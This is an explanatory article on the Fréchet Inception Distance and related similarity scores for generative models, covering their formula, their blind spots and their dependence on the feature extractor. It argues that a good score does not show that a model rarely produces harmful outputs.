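# Limits of distributional similarity scores for evaluating generative models and their safety

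## Generative models, reference images and similarity scores

A similarity score measures how close a generative model's outputs, taken as a set, are to a collection of real data. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz introduced in 2017 to judge image generators. A low FID means that a model's images, as a group, resemble a chosen group of real photographs in the respects that the score measures. People who build or regulate these models also want to know how often they produce harmful material. A good similarity score can look like evidence that a model rarely does so, because images close to harmless photographs ought to be harmless too. How far that reasoning holds depends on how the scores work and on the exact claim about harm.

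### What a generative model produces

A generative model is a program that produces new data, such as images, text or sound, of the same kind as its training data. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading design for image generators in the mid-2010s, one network turns a list of random numbers into an image while a second learns to tell those images from real ones. The first network improves by learning to fool the second. Diffusion models, the usual choice for image generation today, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. A language model writes text by randomly choosing one word fragment at a time, with probabilities that depend on all the text so far.

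A generative model's output depends partly on chance, so the same request gives different results each time. A thousand requests to an image generator for a dog on a beach might produce many retrievers and few greyhounds, most of them in sunshine and a handful with five legs. Every possible picture has some probability of turning up, and these probabilities together make up the model's generative distribution. If the model takes prompts, the distribution also depends on what people type, so the same model will have quite different distributions for landscape requests and portrait requests. Nobody can write down such a distribution for a modern image generator, so evaluators learn about it by sampling the model's output.

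An evaluator can test a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, by hiding the labels on a set of labelled examples and counting how many the classifier gets right. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) contrast this with generative models, where evaluators have to measure the discrepancy between a set of real data points and a set of generated ones. If a model is asked for a dog on a beach, there is no single correct picture to check its output against. Comparing each output with a real photograph pixel by pixel doesn't help either, because two pictures that look identical to a viewer can have very different pixel values if one is shifted a single pixel to the left.

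*CADMA* (2026), which proposes a newer score of the same name, starts from the problem that evaluators cannot access the true distribution of real data. They instead compare a finite sample of real data with a finite sample of generated data. The real sample is called the reference set. The evaluator chooses it, and it may consist of photographs, texts or anything else the model should imitate.

### Judging the outputs as a set

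One alternative is to ask people to tell generated images from real ones. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, do this. Half the images were real ones from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels on a side, and half came from the team's best model. The workers sorted 78.7 per cent of them correctly, where guessing would give 50, and the researchers themselves sorted over 95 per cent correctly. Results also changed drastically when the workers received feedback on their mistakes, because they learned which flaws to look for. Scores that depend this much on the judge and the set-up are hard to compare across laboratories, and Salimans and colleagues wanted an automatic measure.

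Any automatic measure has to account for both fidelity and diversity. Fidelity is the degree to which individual outputs look real, and diversity is the degree to which the outputs together cover the variety of the real data. A model that keeps producing the same flawless photograph of a golden retriever has high fidelity but almost no diversity, while a model that produces blurry images of every breed has high diversity but low fidelity. GANs were prone to mode collapse, in which a model puts most of the probability on a few prototypes and loses the rest of the variety.

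Improving either the fidelity or the diversity of generated images often reduces the other. Many current generators have a setting called classifier-free guidance, which *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) describes as a standard control of this trade-off. At high settings, the diversity of the images collapses.

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score, which rewards both qualities at once. It uses Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories such as dog breeds, vehicles and household objects. Given an image, the classifier returns a probability for each category. If a generated image shows a recognisable object, most of the probability should fall on one category, so a confident label raises the score. The labels should also vary across the whole set of images, so a wide spread of labels raises it too. Measuring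 variety requires many images, and Salimans and colleagues recommended about 50,000.

Salimans and colleagues checked the Inception Score against human raters. Mechanical Turk workers' accuracy at telling generated images from real ones fell from 78.7 to 71.4 per cent when the researchers kept only the top 1 per cent of generated images by score. Real photographs received the best scores, and models that had even partly collapsed received low ones. They presented the score as a "rough guide" for comparing models trained by some other criterion.

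The Inception Score is calculated from generated images alone, with no reference set. It uses real photographs only indirectly, through the Inception classifier's training. If a model is trained to generate images of bedrooms, its score depends on how confidently and how variedly Inception labels those images, which are never compared with photographs of real bedrooms.

### The origin of FID

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) identified this absence of real data as the drawback they wanted to fix. Their main subject was a training method in which the two networks of a GAN learn at different speeds, and they introduced FID, a "quality measure" for models, to show that the method gave better images. They reasoned that generative learning aims for a model whose output matches the observed data, so any distance between the distributions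 of real and generated data can serve as a measure of performance.

To compute FID, researchers pass every real and generated image through the Inception-v3 classifier but stop before it assigns a label. At that stage the network has condensed each image into 2,048 numbers, called features, which the final layer would use to work out the category. A network used this way is called a feature extractor. FID summarizes the features of the real images and those of the generated images by their average and the way their values vary together, then expresses the gap between the two summaries as a single number. Lower is better, and zero means that the summaries match.

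"Inception" in the name refers to the classifier, and "Fréchet" to the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, whose 1906 thesis developed a general idea of distance for objects of any kind. In 1957 he published a paper on how to define a distance between two probability distributions (Wu, 2026, *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*). FID applies that work to the distributions of real and generated images.

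Heusel and colleagues tested FID by spoiling good images on purpose. They took CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and damaged the pictures in six ways, each at increasing strength:

- a blend of random noise over the whole image
- blur
- five black rectangles at random positions
- a swirl that twists the picture around its centre
- stray black and white pixels
- the replacement of a quarter, then a half, then three quarters of the portraits with ImageNet pictures.

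FID rose steadily with the damage in every case. The Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat, or in the worst case moved in the wrong direction. The last test differs from the others because an ImageNet photograph of a lorry is a good photograph, and a score without a reference set cannot detect that it does not belong among portraits.

To give a sense of scale, the paper also shows generated faces at FID values from 500 down to 3. On CelebA, one GAN design reached an FID of 12.5 with the new training method and 21.4 with the ordinary one. On a collection of bedroom photographs, the same design reached 57.5 and 70.4. FID as defined works only for images, so for a text generator Heusel and colleagues compared how often short sequences of characters occurred in generated and in real text. Like FID, this comparison measures how far a collection of many outputs is from a collection of real examples.

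### The usual protocol

For their own image experiments, Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images and compared them with the whole training set, and researchers still use that number. The most common reference set today is ImageNet. The researcher uses the model to generate 50,000 images across the ImageNet categories, extracts their features, and compares a summary of those features with a summary of the real photographs. Because the comparison uses only the summaries, researchers don't need the photographs themselves and share the summaries as files. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026), for example, takes its ImageNet summary from a file that comes with the evaluation software of an earlier diffusion model.

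Reference sets vary in size. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) uses 50,000 generated images per evaluation, but its rebuilt reference sets range from 25,000 images, for a collection of faces, to 1,281,167. The paper evaluates each finished model three times with different random numbers and reports the lowest score.

Papers often report their FID in the first paragraph. In *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion*, Hsu, Wang and Schwing (2026) use one network in place of the three that such generators usually need, and their abstract reports an ImageNet FID of 2.08 as the lowest among the compared models of similar or smaller size. An FID is a distance to one particular reference set, so comparing this 2.08 with the 12.5 that Heusel and colleagues obtained on celebrity portraits would not measure nine years of progress. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry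 of the Reference Dataset* (2026) starts from this dependence on the reference set.

Models that generate images from written descriptions need a different test, because ImageNet has categories but no descriptions. Researchers use COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with short captions written by people. They generate an image from each of about 30,000 captions and compare the results with real COCO photographs. OpenAI's *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) used 30,000 captions sampled from COCO's validation set. *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (2023) called 30,000 such captions the standard evaluation for text-to-image models, and reported an FID of 12.2 for its own system and 9.22 for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator.

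Although each caption belongs to a particular photograph, the score still compares the generated and real images as whole sets and does not match each generated image with its counterpart, as *EvalGIM* (2024), which describes a software library for evaluating image generators, points out. A generated kitchen can look nothing like the one in the original photograph without worsening the score, provided that the generated kitchens as a group resemble the real ones. *EvalGIM* also notes that people usually read FID as a combined indicator of image quality and diversity.

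### The safety claim

Evaluating a model's safety requires a separate quantity, the harm rate. This is the probability that an output is harmful, under a stated definition of harm and a stated distribution of prompts. Counting all nudity as harmful gives a different rate from counting only sexual images of identifiable people, and a model that receives holiday-card requests all day will have a different rate from the same model used by someone trying to abuse it.

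A single output from a generative model can do harm, however good the other 49,999 in a sample of 50,000 are. A model may produce a sexual image of a real person who never agreed to it. It may reproduce a private photograph from its training data, such as a medical picture. The copy can look innocuous and still be harmful because of whose picture it is and where it came from. A language model may write workable instructions for making a poison.

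Someone who calls a model safe could mean any of three claims, in rising order of strength:

1. **A low harm rate on ordinary prompts.** Over the requests that people typically make, harmful outputs are rare on average.
2. **A low harm rate on any prompt.** Whatever anyone types, including a prompt written to provoke harm, the chance of a harmful output stays low.
3. **No harmful output at all.** For every prompt, the probability of a harmful output is zero.

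Each of these claims implies the weaker ones before it, but no weaker claim implies a stronger one. Suppose a service generates ten million images a day, with a harm rate of one in 100,000 on the requests it receives. The claim about ordinary prompts is then arguably true, but the service still produces about a hundred harmful images a day. Now suppose one rare prompt always yields a harmful image. If one request in ten million uses it, the average harm rate hardly changes, but the claim about any prompt is false. The claim of no harmful output is false if even one harmful image is possible, however unlikely.

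Heusel and colleagues designed FID to measure image quality. None of their six tests involved harmful content, and they made no claim about it in the paper. Concluding that a model is safe because its outputs resemble a reference set is therefore a separate inference. It assumes that the reference set contains little or no harmful material, under the definition of harm in use, and that a low score means the share of harmful outputs is close to the share of harmful items in the reference set. If the conclusion is meant to cover the prompts users will actually type, or any prompt they could type, it also assumes that results on ImageNet categories or COCO captions carry over to those prompts.

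## How FID is calculated and what its formula ignores

The FID calculation starts with 2,048 Inception features for each image. Heusel and colleagues took these from the last pooling layer, which averages each feature over the whole picture. A sample of 50,000 generated images becomes a table with 50,000 rows and 2,048 columns, and the reference set becomes another table of the same width. The rest of the calculation uses only these two tables.

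An evaluator then works out the mean and the covariance of each table. The mean, written μ, is the list of the 2,048 column averages. The covariance matrix, written Σ, is a square grid with a row and a column for every feature. Its diagonal holds each feature's variance, which is the average squared deviation from that feature's mean, and the other entries record how strongly two features rise and fall together. The grid contains about 2.1 million different numbers. With r for the real set and g for the generated set, the Fréchet distance (FD) between the two is

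FD = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

FID is the Fréchet distance computed on image features from Inception-v3. The same formula gives scores for videos, sound recordings and protein structures when the features come from other networks.

The mean term, ‖μr − μg‖², is the squared distance between the two means, calculated by summing the squared differences between their 2,048 averages. The covariance term, everything after the plus sign, compares how the two sets vary. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The exponent ½ means a matrix square root, a matrix whose product with itself is ΣrΣg. If both sets have the same covariance matrix Σ, the square root is also Σ, and the term is Tr(Σ + Σ − 2Σ) = 0.

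Many papers instead write the square root as (Σr^½ΣgΣr^½)^½. Luzi, Jenne and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Skew to Assess the Quality of GAN-generated Image Features* that this gives the same result. The trace of the root depends only on the eigenvalues of the matrix under it (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along the directions it leaves unchanged), and both matrices have the same eigenvalues.

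### An example with two features

Suppose the network computes only two features. In the real set, both have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so μr = (0, 0) and Σr is the identity matrix diag(1, 1), which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the generated set, the first feature has mean 1 and variance 4 and nothing else changes, so μg = (1, 0) and Σg = diag(4, 1).

The mean term is 1² + 0² = 1. For the covariance term, ΣrΣg is diag(4, 1) and its square root is diag(2, 1). The matrix inside the trace is therefore diag(1 + 4 − 4, 1 + 1 − 2) = diag(1, 0), and its trace is 1. The FD is 1 + 1 = 2.

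The covariance term is quicker to calculate when multiplying the two covariance matrices in either order gives the same result, as it does here. The term is then the squared difference between the matrices' square roots, according to *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025). For diagonal matrices, these roots contain the standard deviations, so the term is (1 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² = 1.

The FD also depends on correlations between features. Suppose the real set is the same as before and the generated set has the same means of 0 and variances of 1, but its two features have a correlation of 0.96. Each feature on its own looks the same in both sets, but the FD is 0.8 because the generated points lie close to a slanted line while the real ones form a round cloud.

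### Moving one distribution onto another

The formula comes from a transport problem. If one distribution is a heap of sand and the other is the shape the heap should take, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average squared distance that the grains travel.

Wu traces the one-dimensional solution to Fréchet's 1957 paper. Pair each real value with a generated value in any way that uses up both sets. The average squared gap within the pairs is then

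(a − a′)² + σ² + σ′² − 2σσ′ρ

where a and a′ are the two means, σ and σ′ the two standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between paired values. The means and standard deviations stay the same whatever the pairing, so the best pairing is the one with the highest correlation. For two Gaussians (bell curves) the correlation can reach 1, which leaves (a − a′)² + (σ − σ′)². Dowson and Landau worked out the version for many dimensions in 1982, and that is the formula in FID.

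In the example above, the mapping with the smallest average squared distance moves each real point (x, y) to (1 + 2x, y). A point with x = 1 moves to x = 3, and a point with x = −1 stays where it is. The squared distance is (1 + x)², and its average over the real set is 2, which equals the FD calculated earlier.

Image features are not Gaussian, so using a Gaussian formula needs justification. Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are equal only if they agree on the averages of a rich enough family of functions, such as all polynomials. This means comparing the averages of single values, then of squares and products of pairs, then of cubes, and so on without end. "For practical reasons" they stopped after the mean and the covariance. They assumed Gaussian features because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance,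 meaning that it adds the least further information.

Inception features are skewed, as Luzi and colleagues note, so they aren't Gaussian. For non-Gaussian features, Wu cites Gelbrich's 1990 result that the FD can't exceed the squared Wasserstein distance between the actual feature distributions but may fall well below it. Sampling error aside, an FD above zero therefore proves that two feature distributions differ, but they can also differ when the FD is zero.

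### Different distributions with a distance of zero

A variable that takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, as does the standard Gaussian. The FD between them is (0 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.

The coin always gives exactly +1 or −1, while the Gaussian has zero probability of landing exactly on either. Their total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, is therefore 1, the highest possible value. The two still differ greatly if values close to +1 or −1 are counted, because the Gaussian lands within 0.01 of either only about 1 per cent of the time. The squared Wasserstein distance between them is about 0.40, but the FD is 0.

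These gaps matter for harm rates because a harm rate is the probability of an event. The Gaussian gives a value beyond ±3 about once in 370 draws, and the coin never does. If those values stood for harmful outputs, only the Gaussian would produce them, but the FD between the two would still be zero.

Adding more averages to the formula doesn't stop different distributions from scoring zero. Luzi and colleagues extended FID with a term for skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. The coin and the Gaussian are both symmetric, so their extended score is still zero. Luzi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve matches the standard Gaussian in mean, variance and skewness. The extension is also computationally demanding. A full table of skewness for 2,048 features has more than eight billion entries, so they first compress the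 features to fewer dimensions.

Chen states the problem in general form as Proposition 1, which covers any measure of difference that depends only on means and covariances and equals zero when these agree. For every distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, there is a different distribution at distance zero from it. If the given distribution is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one example. If it is Gaussian, the proof replaces its variation in each direction with an independent coin flip scaled to the spread in that direction. The argument does not depend on Inception, so the proposition still holds with a better feature extractor. Chen describes the result as elementary, and earlier papers had already given examples of distinct distributions with an FID of zero.

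The proposition concerns lists of features, and there may be no real set of images with the features it requires. Chen tested this by starting with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and using an optimizer to adjust the pixels until the set's Inception mean and covariance came close to those of an ImageNet reference set. Inception itself stayed fixed. The resulting images still look like noise, yet they scored an FID of 24.7, while 512 real ImageNet photographs from outside the reference set scored 58.6. When Chen repeated the test with CIFAR-10, the optimized noise scored 31.1 and the real images scored 76.0.

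Real photographs score far above zero here because 512 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of this size, and the sampling error inflates the score. The noise images had an advantage because the optimizer fitted them to the same reference used to score them, including its sampling error. A generator in an ordinary evaluation doesn't have access to that reference. The experiment shows that meaningless pictures can get a better FID than real ones, but it doesn't estimate how often a generator that wasn't fitted to the reference would benefit from the same gap.

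Larger samples don't make FID sensitive to differences beyond the mean and covariance. Chen built an artificial distribution of features that falls into two clusters but has the same mean and covariance as the features of real CIFAR-10 images. With 2,000 items in each set, the artificial features scored 24.5 and real images scored 24.3. With 25,000 items, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. The larger sets removed most of the sampling error, but the two distributions still had nearly identical scores.

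### Too much and too little

FD is symmetric, so swapping the real and generated sets doesn't change it. The mean term squares every difference, so a generated average one unit too high adds as much as one that is one unit too low. If some feature responded mainly to blood, a model that produced more blood than the reference and a model that produced less could get the same score. The covariance term also ignores the direction of a difference. For a single feature with a standard deviation of 1 in the real set, generated standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 both add 0.25.

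In generative models, too little spread is typical of mode collapse, and too much often comes from malformed images that resemble nothing in the reference images. Chen simulated both faults by moving real Inception features towards or away from their mean. Features at 0.8 times their original distance from the mean had almost the same FID as features at 1.1 times.

By the formula alone, the 20 per cent shrinkage should have added four times as much to FID as the 10 per cent expansion. But each set held 2,500 items, and at that size most of the score is sampling error. Shrinking the features also shrinks this error, which offsets part of the penalty. Features at 0.9 times their original distance had the lowest FID in this test, 19.43, slightly below the 19.50 of the unchanged features. Chen's own score, ZID, shows separately whether the spread grew or shrank.

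### Shares of the distance by direction

The means and covariances contain the direction of a difference, but the formula loses it by adding everything up. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, recover it by moving the real points onto the generated ones in the way that minimizes the average squared distance moved. Each point moves by some amount along every direction in feature space, where a direction is any weighted combination of the features. The average squared movement along a direction is its share of the FD. For a complete set of directions at right angles to each other, the shares add up exactly to the FD.

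In the two-feature example, points move only along the first feature's axis. That axis has a share of 2 and the other has a share of 0. The two diagonals each have a share of 1, which gives the same total but is less informative. Lee and Kim therefore pick the set of directions that concentrates as much of the distance as possible in the first few.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, run with 50 denoising steps per image, had an FID of 14.6 when compared with 30,000 COCO photographs. One of the 2,048 directions in the feature space accounted for 24.0 per cent of that score, and the next two accounted for 3.8 and 2.5 per cent.

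To find out what these directions correspond to, Lee and Kim used CLIP, a network that rates how well a text fits an image. They wrote 24 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each pair, they took the COCO photographs that CLIP rated closest to each description and subtracted one group's average Inception features from the other's to get a direction. The leading direction most resembled the one for simple composition. The generated pictures lay on the simple side, 0.69 standard deviations from the real ones on average, so the largest part of the FID came from Stable Diffusion's tendency to generate lone subjects. The second direction was a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting. The averages along it matched, but the generated pictures had 0.56 times the variance of the real ones. The third direction concerned food,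 and the generated pictures had 1.16 times the variance along it.

This helps to explain why more denoising steps worsen Stable Diffusion's FID on COCO even though they raise its ImageReward scores, which predict how much people will like an image. When Lee and Kim went from 15 steps to 50, two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the leading direction. The extra steps moved the images further towards single subjects and away from COCO's busy scenes. When either of two collections of face portraits was the reference instead, more steps moved the average features closer to the reference and FID improved. Much of what FID measured in these tests was therefore subject matter, and a reader who took it as a measure of individual image quality would have drawn the wrong conclusion on COCO.

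A serious defect can account for only a small share of the FD, as an example from biology shows. Proteins fold into spirals called alpha helices and flatter structures called beta sheets. Lee and Kim generated 467 protein structures with a model called La-Proteina and compared them with real ones, using features from a protein network. They found no beta sheets in 58 per cent of the generated proteins. Yet the direction that separates helices from sheets accounted for only 5.5 per cent of the FD, while one that Lee and Kim associate with unnaturally regular structure accounted for 66 per cent. A biologist could not have learned from the total FD alone that most of the sample lacked beta sheets.

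The names of the directions are approximate. Lee and Kim built a direction for simple composition from CLIP's ratings, and it accounts for 10.9 per cent of the FID by itself, less than half the share of the leading direction named after it. The decomposition also uses the same means and covariances as FID, so when these match, every share is zero and it cannot distinguish the coin from the Gaussian either.

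### What FID does well

FID takes little compute and needs no human raters or new training. Each image passes once through an old and fairly small network, and the rest is some averaging and one matrix square root. FID is also reproducible, since two laboratories with the same images and software should get the same number. However, Lee and Kim report that the square-root routine in most implementations can return spurious imaginary numbers when a set has too few items, and that the software for the protein version fails on 32 structures but works on 40.

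Luzi and colleagues, who set out to improve on FID, say it correlates strongly with human judgement and detects mode collapse within a single category. Chen also found many cases in which FID worked. A CIFAR-10 diffusion model scored 173.6 with five denoising steps and 130.8 with 25, while real images scored 121.0 at the same small sample size. Chen also restricted a face generator's random inputs so that its pictures became more and more alike. FID rose as the restriction tightened, from 6.97 at the mildest level to 57.89 at the strongest, with 5,000 images per set.

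Chen's most systematic test used real CIFAR-10 features altered in eight ways, each at a mild and a severe level, and counted how often the severe version got the worse score. By chance, this would happen about 50 times out of 100. Each set had only 200 items.

| Change to the features | Pairs that FID ordered correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Shift of the average | 98 |
| Linear dependence between features | 100 |
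| Points unlike any real data | 100 |
| Loss of diversity | 27 |
| Nonlinear dependence, same mean and covariance | 45 |
| Skewness, same mean and covariance | 50 |
| Different tails, same mean and covariance | 52 |
| Separate clusters, same mean and covariance | 55 |

FID was nearly perfect when the change moved the mean or altered the covariance in a way that sampling error could not offset. When the mean and covariance stayed the same, it did no better than guessing, as expected from the formula. It did worse than guessing on diversity, which the error-shrinking effect described above would explain.

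FID succeeded in the distortion tests by Heusel and colleagues, rising steadily with all six kinds of damage to celebrity portraits. They computed the reference mean and covariance from the whole CelebA collection and compared them with those of 50,000 randomly chosen portraits at each level of damage. The levels were far apart, with blended noise making up a quarter, a half and then three quarters of an image, and stray black and white pixels covering 10, 20 and 30 per cent of an image. The contamination test replaced portraits with ImageNet pictures, five drawn from each category. Even the mildest version replaced one portrait in four, so the test does not show how FID responds to one foreign picture in a thousand.

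## How the feature extractor shapes the score

FID uses only the 2,048 Inception features of each image, so a difference between images that doesn't affect those features cannot change the score. The same is true of any score computed only from extracted features, so a better formula cannot recover information the extractor discarded.

The feature extractor inevitably loses some information. Inception-v3 takes in 299-by-299-pixel pictures with three colour values per pixel, or about 2.1 million bits. Its features, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up 65,536 bits. There are far more possible pictures than possible lists of features, so many different pictures must have the same features.

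Which pictures get similar features depends on how the network was trained. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training for recognition encourages features that are insensitive to texture, sharpness and other aspects of appearance that don't affect the category. Averaging in the pooling layer removes more information, because a feature that is strong in one corner can give the same average as one that is weak everywhere.

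### Closeness in features and closeness of images

A result called the data-processing inequality makes this loss precise for some distances, including total variation distance (TV). Take any event that concerns features, such as "feature 17 is above 0.5". Certain images have features that meet this condition, so the same event can also be described as "the image is one of those". Both descriptions have the same probability. In symbols, with φ for the extractor, X for a random image and A for a set of feature lists,

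P(φ(X) ∈ A) = P(X ∈ φ⁻¹(A))

where φ⁻¹(A) is the set of all images whose features fall in A. Every event about features is therefore also an event about images, but many events about images have no counterpart in the features. TV is the largest difference in probability over all events. A search through only some of the events can't find a larger difference than a search through all of them, so

TV(features) ≤ TV(images)

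Suppose the reference images show equal numbers of dogs and cats, all wearing collars, and a model generates images of equal numbers of dogs and cats without collars. If an extractor keeps only the species, the two sets have identical feature distributions, so the TV between those distributions is 0. The TV between the images themselves is 1, because every reference image shows a collar and no generated image does.

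The TV between the feature distributions is a lower bound on the TV between the image distributions. Even with a small feature TV, the image TV can be anywhere from that value up to 1.

Jia and colleagues use a related inequality, about how much information features carry about image quality, to conclude that any compression not designed to preserve this information must lose some of it. The inequality doesn't prove this, because its two sides can be equal. An extractor may keep a distinction it wasn't trained to keep, and only a test can show whether it does. They propose describing each picture by 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096, using a network trained to rebuild pictures from such codes. They call these codes lossless, but 128 of them hold 1,536 bits, compared with about 1.6 million for a picture 256 pixels on a side. The codes must therefore lose some details, though they may keep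 some that Inception loses.

The Fréchet distance (FD) doesn't satisfy the inequality because it depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten multiplies the FD by 100, though the images stay the same. But the FD is computed from features alone, so it is zero whenever the two feature distributions are identical, even if the images differ. The FD also discards some information about the features, so it can be zero when their distributions differ, as with the coin and the Gaussian.

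### Harm that barely changes the features

If an extractor gives the same features to a sexual image of an adult and to one of a minor, no score computed on those features can distinguish a model that produces only the first kind from a model that produces the second. Inception was not trained to tell these images apart, since its ImageNet labels do not include people's ages.

If the features are only nearly the same, the score can change, but not by much. Suppose harmful images replace a share p of a model's outputs, and each replacement moves an output's features by a distance of at most d. The average squared movement is at most pd², so the FD between the old and new output sets is also at most pd². Because the square root of the FD satisfies the triangle inequality, the root of the FD to the reference set can change by at most d√p. For example, if the FD was 9, d is 1 and harmful images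 replace 1% of the outputs, the root moves from 3 to somewhere between 2.9 and 3.1. The new FD is between 8.41 and 9.61, so the harmful images could even have improved the score.

No feature extractor can determine from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its use, because the pixels don't contain that information. Two photographs can be identical in every pixel but differ in whether the person shown consented. An evaluator would have to know who the person is and what they agreed to.

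An extractor built to detect a particular harm could preserve distinctions that depend on visible properties such as age or violence. However, researchers have mostly studied general-purpose extractors and asked whether the resulting scores match people's opinions of image quality.

### ImageNet categories in the score

Inception's final layer scores each category with a single weighted sum of the features. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues argued in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) that the features are therefore close to a list of ImageNet categories. They tested the consequences on pictures from StyleGAN2, a leading GAN of the time.

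"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" tested which parts of an image affect FID by calculating the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated images, adding one more image, and measuring how sensitive the score was to each region of the added image. For portraits, the most influential regions were mostly outside the face. They coincided with the object to which Inception gave the highest probability, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. For pictures of cats, the influential regions were mostly on the cat, because ImageNet has several categories of cat.

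Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then improved FID without changing the generator. They sorted 50,000 real images by Inception's most likely category and counted the images in each. They drew generated images, discarding any whose category was already full, until the counts matched. Across five image collections, FID fell by between 8.4 and 11.3 per cent. For the portraits it went from 5.30 to 4.70. The selected portraits now matched the real ones in how often Inception's top category was "seat belt" or "bow tie", but the faces showed no sign of being more realistic. When they recomputed the Fréchet distance with features from CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's categories, it fell by only 0.3 to 2.1 per cent.

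A stronger version of the test started from 250,000 generated images. The researchers gave each image a weight, adjusted the weights to lower FID as far as they could, and drew 50,000 images with probability proportional to weight. This lowered FID by 42 to 72 per cent, and for the portraits it fell from 5.30 to 1.78. Random samples showed no clear improvement, although a drop that large would normally count as a breakthrough and should be visible in the images. The tenth of the images with the highest weights and the tenth with the lowest both contained realistic and visibly flawed faces, in roughly equal proportions. The CLIP-based distance fell by 4 to 11 per cent, so the images may have improved slightly.

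Something similar can happen by accident. In Projected FastGAN, the network that learns to tell generated images from real ones starts from a classifier trained on ImageNet. On portraits, Projected FastGAN reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, but many more of its faces were distorted. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the classifier led the generator to copy the ImageNet-like aspects of the photographs. StyleGAN2 scored much better on the CLIP-based distance, in line with human judgement.

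They did not recommend abandoning FID. In their view, it reliably shows when training has failed and works well for following one training run or comparing settings of one design. It becomes risky when used to compare very different designs, as papers commonly do.

### Extractors and human judges

A year later, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared scores with human judgement on a much larger scale. The study used 41 generators trained on four image collections (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, portraits and bedrooms), and each generator produced 100,000 images. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether single images were real or generated, giving about 207,000 answers in total. Stein and colleagues called the share of wrong answers the human error rate. A higher rate meant more convincing images.

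Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and did about as well as GANs on the fourth, which contained portraits. Yet FID often ranked GANs higher. Except on CIFAR-10, whose images are very small, none of the common scores based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate. The strong correlation with human judgement that Luzi and colleagues attribute to FID therefore doesn't hold for these models.

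Stein and colleagues repeated the scores with eight other extractors. The following agreed much better with people:

- DINOv2, which learns from images without labels
- a large version of CLIP
- MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures
- DreamSim, a combination of networks adjusted to match human judgements of similarity, though not on ImageNet.

SwAV, another network trained without labels and an earlier candidate to replace Inception, did poorly. The choice of extractor mattered far more in this experiment than the choice of formula, since the Fréchet distance and a distance from the MMD family (which includes the later CMMD) ranked the models almost identically on the same features.

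FID also rewards diversity, which people can't judge from one image at a time, so diversity might have explained the disagreement. Stein and colleagues checked this by measuring the variety of images within each ImageNet category. One GAN, GigaGAN, matched the variety of the real photographs less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID. They also found no sign that participants had mistaken unusual photographs for fakes. They recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2 in all such scores.

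The participants judged only realism. A convincing image of abuse would raise a model's human error rate just as much as a convincing image of a dog, so an extractor that agrees with these judgements isn't necessarily more sensitive to harm.

Stability AI released the text-to-image model SDXL in 2023. It reported a worse FID on COCO for SDXL than for earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, although people preferred SDXL's pictures. Lee and Kim's analysis of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests how this can happen, since much of that model's COCO score reflected how busy its scenes were. All these generators are now several years old, and newer ones can reach much lower FIDs.

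### Training a generator on FID

Researchers have long improved FID indirectly, by trying new designs and keeping those that scored well. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained generators on the score itself. Sample size had been the obstacle, because a training step usually handles at most about 1,000 images, too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows. Calculating the generator's update from 50,000 images at every step would take too much computing.

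The FD-loss method calculates the Fréchet distance from running averages of the features' means and products over many recent batches, then adjusts the generator using only the current batch. The real photographs enter the process only as a stored mean and covariance, so the generator trains on the same numbers that the evaluator will later compare it with.

Yang and colleagues applied FD-loss to generators that other researchers had trained. When they estimated the distance from single batches of 1,024 images, the FID of a small generator, pMF-B, worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. With the running average, it fell to 0.81. The FID of pMF-H, the largest generator in the same family, fell from 2.29 to 0.72. pMF-H produces each image in one step, while diffusion models commonly take dozens.

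Real photographs scored worse than that. ImageNet's separate validation set of 50,000 photographs had an FID of 1.68 when compared with the training photographs, which serve as the reference. By this measure, the generated pictures resembled the training photographs more closely than other real ImageNet photographs did.

Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same category, and collected 2,929 votes on which grid looked better. Participants preferred the trained generators' images to those from the versions they started from. But they preferred the real validation photographs even to images from the strongest generator in the test, a version of pMF-H with an FID of 0.77.

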